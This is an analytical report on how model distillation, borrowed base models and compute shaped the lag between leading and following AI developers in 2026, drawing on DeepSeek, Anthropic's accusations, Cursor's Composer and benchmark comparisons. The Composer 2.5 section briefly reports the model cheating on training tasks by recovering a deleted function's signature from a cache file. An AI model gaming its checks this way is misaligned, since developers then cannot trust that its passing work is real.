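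More inference compute made up for some of the loss in mathematics. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.3 percent on the AIME. R1 scored 86.7 percent with majority voting, or one more question right out of 30.

None of the six models beat R1 in any column of the table. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. It expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve the small models substantially, but left that experiment to others.

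### The accusations of 2026

DeepSeek gave away R1's outputs, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from copying Claude and does not sell access to it in China. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

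Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which yields chains of thought for training. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's coding and tool use abilities. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

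Anthropic published larger numbers in September. The table combines the February figures with the later ones, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. All the figures are minimums, and they cover different periods.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
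| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | not given |
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

None of the three companies accused in February had replied in public or to journalists when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the accusation against it in June. On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory, and the next day China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a ministry spokesperson described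 distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. For DeepSeek, it says it traced accounts to individual researchers. It described this evidence in February but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses the accusations to argue for export controls.

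A count of exchanges, even if accurate, does not show how much a model improved, because a company can collect another model's outputs and still owe most of its progress to its own work. The July dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about how much distillation had contributed. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence of this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions one distillation case that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, Anthropic's most capable types.

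The likely number of tokens gives a rough idea of how much the data could have helped. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. That could have helped with particular skills, but it is too little to explain much of DeepSeek's position in early 2026. The 12.1 million exchanges alleged for July would be more than 90 billion tokens, which is enough to matter. DeepSeek attributes the post-training gains of V4.1-Flash, which came two months later, to tasks it built itself, and nothing public shows whether Claude's answers contributed.

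Buying such data is cheap compared with frontier reinforcement learning. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, while half of Grok 4's estimated training cost was $245 million.

### Several-fold, but probably not tenfold

In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by several-fold but less than tenfold. It based this guess on a few comparisons that are hard to combine. The distilled Qwen models matched other models on GPQA Diamond with several times less pretraining compute, and on MATH with at least hundreds of times less. Olmo 3, which used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only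 56 percent of the time.

These comparisons measure savings in compute, data and parameters respectively, so "several-fold" is an informed guess. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. For instance, OpenAI's mini models are often weak at recalling facts. The saving is therefore largest for a developer that wants one narrow skill.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that copying can replace reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites his view that to reason well across many environments, a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own trial and error. One reason is that a teacher's answers contain the teacher's mistakes and recoveries, but the student makes different mistakes. In a task with hundreds of steps, an early error can put the student in a situation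 that none of the examples cover.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A developer with no training pipeline for a skill can improve massively by collecting data from the model that is best at it. But much of what developers do with a rival's model is more mundane, such as cleaning and refining data they already have.

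DeepSeek's later work mostly supports Lambert. V3.2 needed further reinforcement learning to catch up with the specialist models used to train it. V4 skipped that last stage, but DeepSeek had trained every specialist with reinforcement learning, and the new method needs the specialists' probabilities for each token. DeepSeek can read those from its own models, but a developer using a rival's chatbot normally sees only the finished text.

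Anthropic's allegations, if true, support the same conclusion, because DeepSeek would have had no use for Claude as a reward model unless it was doing its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that distillers try to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Using a leader's model in these ways makes the follower's training cheaper without limiting how good the follower's model can become, since a model that practises on tasks with a reliable checker can find solutions the leader's model would have missed.

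The R1 experiment is still good evidence that copying can replace a lot of reinforcement learning when the student is small and the task is self-contained. No comparable public experiment covers long agentic tasks in the largest models, where Lambert's argument matters most.

### How leaders can respond

Leading developers can make their models' outputs harder to collect. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from the start. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect distillation in its traffic, tightened checks on the types of account that distillers abused most, and begun sharing information with other developers. It later changed its programming interface, a change that it says makes distillation harder but may require adjustments to applications that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation.

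In October Anthropic reported that, in early results, its safeguards reduced the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent, while blocking harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. That would cut MiniMax's estimated 100 billion tokens to between 1 billion and 10 billion. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion, so a limit of 1 billion might stop a similar effort, but 10 billion would be enough for it. If Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total about 1.2 trillion tokens, and even a 99 percent reduction would leave about 12 billion. The restrictions therefore have to work almost perfectly to stop a determined company. They might be more effective against attempts to copy long agentic tasks, because each task takes many tokens.

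In June 2026 Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier models, at first without telling users when the restriction applied. After an outcry, it apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). This kind of restriction also affects honest customers, which limits how strict a company can make it.

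A leader can also delay release or offer its best model only to selected customers. If a follower needs three months to collect a newly released model's answers and train on them, its copy will trail the original by at least three months. If the leader keeps the model to itself for three months before releasing it, the lag will be at least six months.

But a leader that delays releasing its best model earns nothing from it in the meantime, and it needs revenue to pay for the next increase in compute. A delay also achieves little if a competitor releases an equally good model first. According to the American agencies, Chinese companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, so a distiller that loses access to one leader's model can turn to another's.

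### Cursor's Composer models

Once a model's parameters are public, access restrictions cannot undo their release. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which accounted for roughly a quarter of the total training compute. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model's origin in March 2026 after users noticed references to Kimi.

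Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the model further, first by continuing its pretraining on mostly code data and then with reinforcement learning. In an earlier test on a smaller Qwen model, more of this continued pretraining had led to higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

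It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in sessions that closely imitated real Cursor sessions and had the same tools that customers use. The training method was a variant of GRPO, and the model never trained on the same task twice. Both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose during training. This is some evidence that the training added abilities as well as reliability, and it comes from a much larger model than most academic experiments use.

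For reinforcement learning, Cursor spread its GPUs over three regions instead of relying on one giant data centre, and a partner company generated rollouts in the United States and Europe. Because each training step changes the parameters only slightly, Cursor could send the changes to distant sites as a few gigabytes. A follower with scattered or rented chips can do the same, though it still needs ordinary computers to run the sandboxes. Cursor's system could manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes in each cluster.

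For Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from Kimi K2.5 and trained for longer. Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's share of the total compute at 85 percent. Cursor does not publish totals in FLOP or say how much of its share was reinforcement learning. But the shares imply that Cursor's training compute grew from about 3 times that of the base model to 5.7 times, an increase of roughly 90 percent.

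Cursor also used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to make them. An agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the program's existing tests. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor also changed how it corrected small mistakes in long rollouts. It inserted a hint where the model had gone wrong, then trained the model to act the same way without the hint.

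The next table shows results on Cursor's own benchmark, made from real Cursor sessions, and on two public ones. Cursor calculated the cost per task from list prices. For Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the first two columns are for the highest setting.

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 (%) | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9 | $0.87 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
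| Composer 2 | 52.2 | $0.56 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | $0.55 | 69.3 | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8 | $11.02 | 69.4 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3 | $4.37 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9 | $18.02 | not given | not given |

On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 doubled the score of its base model and came within 2 points of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a small fraction of their price. Fable 5 scored almost 10 points higher than Composer 2.5, but much of that lead came from longer answers. At its lowest setting, Fable 5 used only slightly more tokens than Composer 2.5 and led by 1 point, though it cost ten times as much.

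CursorBench favours Composer, which Cursor trained in the same environment and on similar tasks. Composer's results on public tests are more mixed. GPT-5.5 led Composer 2.5 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured 65.1 percent for Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot reported 73.0, which is less than a point below Composer 2. Part of Composer 2's apparent gain over Kimi K2.5 may therefore come from fitting the model to Cursor's software. However, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the newer Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's independent index of coding agents.

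Composer 2 and 2.5 make an unusually informative comparison because the base model, the cost per task and the number of tokens per task hardly changed between them. The score rose by 11 points. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that a tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points, and at that rate 90 percent more compute would add only 4 or 5 points. Ord's figure comes from a mathematics exam, so it may not apply to coding, but better tasks and methods probably produced a good part of the 11-point gain.

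### What each approach can close

The value of a borrowed base model depends on pretraining's share of the total compute. For R1 in early 2025, pretraining took about 95 percent of the GPU-hours, so a developer able to start from V3 would have saved nearly all of them. The base accounted for about 25 percent of the compute for Composer 2 and only 15 percent for Composer 2.5. If Cursor had trained an equivalent base itself, it would have used less than a fifth more compute on Composer 2.5. The full saving is larger, because Cursor also avoided the experiments and failed runs behind Kimi K2.5 and did not need a team that could pretrain a trillion-parameter model. But as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, a free base model covers a smaller share of the cost of competing.

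Distillation helps with the growing part of the cost. It works fastest for skills that a leader's answers show in full, such as solving a mathematics problem, and does less for factual knowledge and long tasks. Leaders can obstruct it, and followers always have to wait for a model to copy. Makers of open-weight models may also stop releasing them. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba and Meta were moving towards closed models.

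A developer can also benefit from one company's model and another's outputs at once. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, as Anthropic's accusation suggests, then Cursor's Composer inherited some of the benefit through that model, without Cursor copying anything from Anthropic.

Imitation alone is unlikely to put a follower ahead of its teacher, though a follower that copies different skills from several leaders could beat each of them at something. Reinforcement learning on another developer's base model can put a company ahead in a narrow field. In March 2026, Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on the version of CursorBench then in use, above Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and just below GPT-5.4 at 63.9. It was far ahead of the models from Moonshot, which had supplied its base. By July, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code had matched Composer 2 on the newer version of CursorBench, but Composer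 2.5 scored 10 points higher.

Cursor did not think that starting from another developer's model would be enough for its next one. While selling Composer 2.5, it was already working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the total compute.

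## How far apart developers stood in 2026

In 2026 government institutes, research groups and bloggers measured how far followers trailed the leading developers. For the strongest open-weight models, they found lags of about six weeks to eight months. Most compared open-weight developers with closed ones, or Chinese developers with American ones, rather than one company with another. The open-weight and Chinese groups overlap because Chinese companies made most of the best open-weight models.

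### How researchers measured the lag

The simplest method compares release dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. This lag keeps growing until the follower releases something better. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

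Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates how difficult each test is and how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones, then gives each AI model the ability score that best predicts its results. An AI model can therefore get a score without taking every test, and hard tests can still separate the leaders once they all do well on easy ones.

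The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), used a simpler version of the same idea to evaluate DeepSeek's V4-Pro:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times V4-Pro's.

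Two other measurements cover only cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests.

| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 130 days at release |
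| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and American models | 8 months |
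| AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and closed models, cybersecurity | 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's two averages cover different periods. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months between 2023 and the time of Epoch AI's analysis.

Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, so the decline in Raschka's first three figures was not as steady as it looks. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at 8 ECI points and four months, slightly more than the 7 points and three months in its earlier analysis. The gap narrowed in cybersecurity, where AISI found lags of four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder.

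### Why the answers differ

The choice of tests makes the biggest difference to the measured gap, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) shows for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), based on the paper's preliminary score of 155.5. Agentic tasks and short coding problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. The ECI also includes FrontierMath, where K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

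K3 was weaker still in cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models. The best open-weight model in that field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu). It scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), while the leaders had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. The researchers were arguing that Z.ai had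 released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, but the five-month gap is close to Epoch AI's figure.

Developers also choose which tests to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4-Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. (DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months.) The individual scores explain much of the disagreement:

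| Test (%) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 97 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixing | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench, translating software between languages | 44 | 78 |

The last two tests use private tasks, so developers could not easily train for them. Both models also score well below the maximum on these tests, whereas they are near it in mathematics. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, so its figure is more credible than one based on tests a developer selected.

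Even with the same tests, the measured lag depends on how one counts. New models come out every few weeks or months, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. Counting back to the stronger model gives a shorter lag than counting back to the weaker one. For Kimi K3, the ECI lag is 4.4 months behind the stronger model and 5.3 months behind the weaker one, while trend lines fitted to American and Chinese models give 6.1 months. Raschka counts from the release of the weights, which for K3 came about ten days after the announcement. His 130-day lag for R1 is also measured from the release of o1-preview, which was weaker than the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared with R1.

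Epoch AI's 8-point gap also corresponds to different numbers of months depending on the comparison. Epoch AI reports that the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, but the average lag in the same analysis was four months.

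A percentage gap is even less useful for judging how much time separates developers. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. However, every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 had come from the United States.

Extrapolating such figures is risky. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He then repeated the analysis for 18 benchmarks and found that their average lag stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the lag on the related Progress Index was 93 days by Raschka's count.

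### Models that leaders keep to themselves

These measurements miss models that a company has built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated ECI score. Someone comparing only public models would therefore date this level of ability 105 days later than Anthropic's employees could have.

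Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on the Progress Index and was 175 days behind it at release. If the February version of Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was 280 days behind what Anthropic had internally. Followers also finish models before they release them, so adding the full 105-day difference to every lag would overstate the gap. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that American companies test the safety of their models more thoroughly, which could account for about a month of difference.

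The same article distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. It forecasts from its trend lines that Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90 percent range of about 9 to 14 months. The 11-month figure is about twice K3's lag, and is more relevant to how long a leader's present abilities will stay exclusive.

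### Compute and chips

Developers differ much more in resources than in scores. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Stanford figures cited by Caixin Global (2026).

The difference also appears in individual data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites gives only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, since a developer can spread its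 work over many data centres.

Epoch AI has also estimated the training compute of some individual models. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

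Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of its score with about an eleventh of the compute. It also scored about the same as Grok 4, which xAI trained with 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so their order is not reliable, but training compute alone clearly predicts a model's score poorly.

American export controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can buy, but some chips are smuggled in. Trade data suggest that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Amodei had argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but probably not $10 billion. The reported value of DeepSeek's chips implies an average price of about $20,000 each, and at that price $3 billion would buy about 150,000 Hopper chips. That would be three times as many chips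 as DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025, but far fewer than the millions of GPUs in the data centres American companies are building.

Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries. Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand discussed this "remote access loophole" in December in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026). They link to a November ChinaTalk article, *The Remote Access Rule Will Slow China's AI*. If the rule does slow Chinese AI, the effect will appear in models released in 2027, because the 2026 models were trained before the rule.

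Domestic chips are a partial substitute. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5* (2026) that it adapted the model from the first day to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said in December that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash. A chip that can serve customers can probably generate rollouts too, so Huawei's chips may relieve the shortage in reinforcement learning sooner than in pretraining.

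The shortage was still serious in July. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* mentions that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching K3 because it did not have enough compute.

### What is known about Kimi K3's reinforcement learning

Developers had become less open about RL compute by 2026. DeepSeek disclosed enough about R1-Zero to calculate its total RL compute, but the published accounts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 give only the scale of the equipment. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. It trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. This resembles DeepSeek's use of specialists.

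If each sandbox hosted one rollout of 30,000 tokens, the rollouts would total 1.5 trillion tokens. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the total compute would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10 percent utilisation, this would take 3.6 million H800 GPU-hours and cost about $7 million at $2 per hour. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because some sandboxes served only for evaluation, many reasoning tasks need no sandbox, and the rollout length is a guess.

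Even so, the estimate is more than ten times the minimum for DeepSeek's V3.2, released seven months earlier, but only about 3 percent of the $245 million that Grok 4's reinforcement learning may have cost. Moonshot therefore seems to have scaled up quickly while spending far less on the final run than xAI had a year before.

Z.ai describes its methods for GLM-5 in more detail than its budget. It developed asynchronous algorithms that let the model keep learning from long agentic tasks, which it says improved planning and self-correction. Lambert's podcast gives rough December scores for the successors on the latest Artificial Analysis index: Kimi K3.1 Pro was in the low 40s, Ergo at 38 and GLM-5.3 perhaps in the low 30s. There are no comparable figures for the RL compute of K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the progress between versions came from more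 RL compute.

### Testing Amodei's forecast

Amodei was right that RL spending would soon reach hundreds of millions of dollars, but the companies with the most chips had not pulled as far ahead as his argument implies. If methods don't improve, a developer with a tenth as much compute as another should be 17 to 25 months behind, but public models in 2026 were only two to eight months apart.

If leaders and followers share better methods, the expected lag falls to about 11 months, because effective compute then grows 11.2-fold a year (fourfold from chips and 2.8-fold from algorithms). Running the same calculation backwards gives the effective compute ratio that each measured lag implies:

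effective compute ratio = 11.2 to the power of the lag in years

| Measured lag | Effective compute ratio | Further help needed to offset a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.5 | 6.5-fold |
| 95 days (Kimi K3) | 1.9 | 5.3-fold |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 2.2 | 4.5-fold |
| 8 months (V4-Pro, CAISI) | 5.0 | 2-fold |

So if a follower had a tenth of the leader's compute, something else must have made that compute two to six and a half times as effective. The tenfold ratio is uncertain. It is too low for Zhipu, because in Epoch AI's comparison Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, but the comparison does not cover Moonshot or DeepSeek.

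Better engineering by the trailing developers does not seem to be enough to close the gap. Moonshot says K3 gets 2.5 times as much improvement from a given amount of training compute as K2 did. K2 came out about a year earlier, so this gain is close to the ordinary rate of progress in algorithms, and K3 would have needed most of it just to keep pace with the leaders.

Followers may gain more by copying methods from each other. K3 uses a form of compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced with V2, a variant of DeepSeek's system for balancing experts, and another part of DeepSeek's expert design. Moonshot then published its own improvements. Each of these companies can draw on experiments that the others paid for, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep most of their results from each other. Comparing one leader's budget with one follower's therefore overstates the follower's disadvantage in research.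 The leaders can read the same publications, but they gain less if they have already made the same discoveries.

Distillation could account for the rest. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a compute disadvantage several-fold, but less than tenfold, which would cover most of the right-hand column. This shows only that distillation is consistent with the figures, because any other explanation of the right size would be too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, which would fit distillation on a larger scale. But the article also suggests other possible explanations: following is easier than leading, the index covers skills that respond well to reinforcement learning, and it may have picked out the two Chinese companies whose bets paid off.

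Weak tests and unreleased models can explain part of why followers appear so close to the leaders. If CAISI's estimate of eight months is more accurate than Raschka's two or three, and leaders are typically another one to three months ahead internally, the real lag is 9 to 11 months. The formula gives about the same lag for a tenfold compute deficit with shared methods and no distillation. If the public indices are right and followers hold back models for as long as leaders do, the extra help has to be about fivefold. The first case seems more plausible for unfamiliar and difficult tasks, where held-out tests show the largest gaps, and the second for everyday coding and agentic work.

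The two-year lead that Amodei hoped for had not appeared by the end of 2026. This is consistent with his reasoning that the gap would widen as the ratio of compute grew, because Epoch AI guessed in April, with low confidence, that the overall ratio between American and Chinese companies had not changed much. A constant ratio should produce a roughly constant lag, which is what most of the measurements show.

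Amodei's argument is worse at explaining which developers lead. Amazon can afford far more chips than Moonshot, yet Amazon's Ergo matched the level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, while Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September. Amazon had closed its main AI research lab in July. Chips are of little use to a company without a strong research team and a steady training programme, as xAI's experience after Grok 4 also suggests. But at the top, the field looked much as Amodei expected. In October, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had ECI scores of 169, 169 and 166, a difference of less than three months at the usual rate of progress.

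### Will the gap keep moving in cycles?

SemiAnalysis explains the narrow gap of 2026 differently. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each began when a leading company turned new research into a much better product. Other developers then worked out what the leader had done, copied it and closed the gap. They ran tests typical of each era on its main models, and found that the time open-weight developers took to match the closed model that started the era halved from one era to the next.

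SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which the gap is widest when a method is new, whereas Amodei expected it to be narrowest then. R1 fits either account, because OpenAI had led for four months before DeepSeek caught up at low cost. The following years fit the cycle better. In December 2025, soon after Claude Opus 4.5 had set off a rapid improvement in agents, DeepSeek thought the gap was widening, but by July 2026 Kimi K3 and GLM models could do much of the same work.

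The evidence that catch-up keeps getting faster is limited, however. The trend rests on only two halvings across three eras, and SemiAnalysis chose the eras and their tests in hindsight. It also measured the time taken to match each era's first closed model, which the leader may have surpassed long before then. For example, OpenAI had already shown o3 by the time R1 roughly matched o1. The time needed to match an era's first model can therefore shrink while the lag behind the current leader stays the same, as that lag did on average across Dborin's 18 benchmarks.

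If the gap does move in cycles, measurements from late 2026 may understate it, because they were taken after followers had about a year to learn how to train agents. The next new method would then reopen the gap for a while, regardless of how the ratio of compute had changed. The two accounts could both be partly right, because followers can copy a method within months but still have to pay for the runs that use it.

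Moonshot expects compute to matter more. According to two summaries of its K3 technical report, Moonshot argues that open-weight developers had improved their reinforcement learning quickly while most of their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes the problem as a ceiling that comes from applying better and better methods to base models of the same size. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot expected open-weight models to converge with one another as a result, while the gap to the best closed models widened. That agrees with the experiments on chess and mathematics, in which better base models gained more from each increase in RL compute.

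Moonshot's remedy was a base model with 2.78 trillion parameters. K3 has more than twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro, so generating each token of a rollout takes more than twice as much compute. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that more efficient attention and faster training software helped free up compute for the reinforcement learning. Such savings can offset one increase in size, but a company that already has to turn customers away will find the next increase harder without more chips.

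Tang Jie of Zhipu also said, in a remark Epoch AI quoted in April, that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening, though he had a commercial interest in saying the opposite. He spoke before Zhipu released GLM-5.3 and Moonshot released K3, both of which did well on several measures. Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies were building data centres with millions of GPUs while export controls and limited domestic production held Chinese companies back. It was much less certain about later years, since smuggling, rented chips and Chinese manufacturing could all change the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

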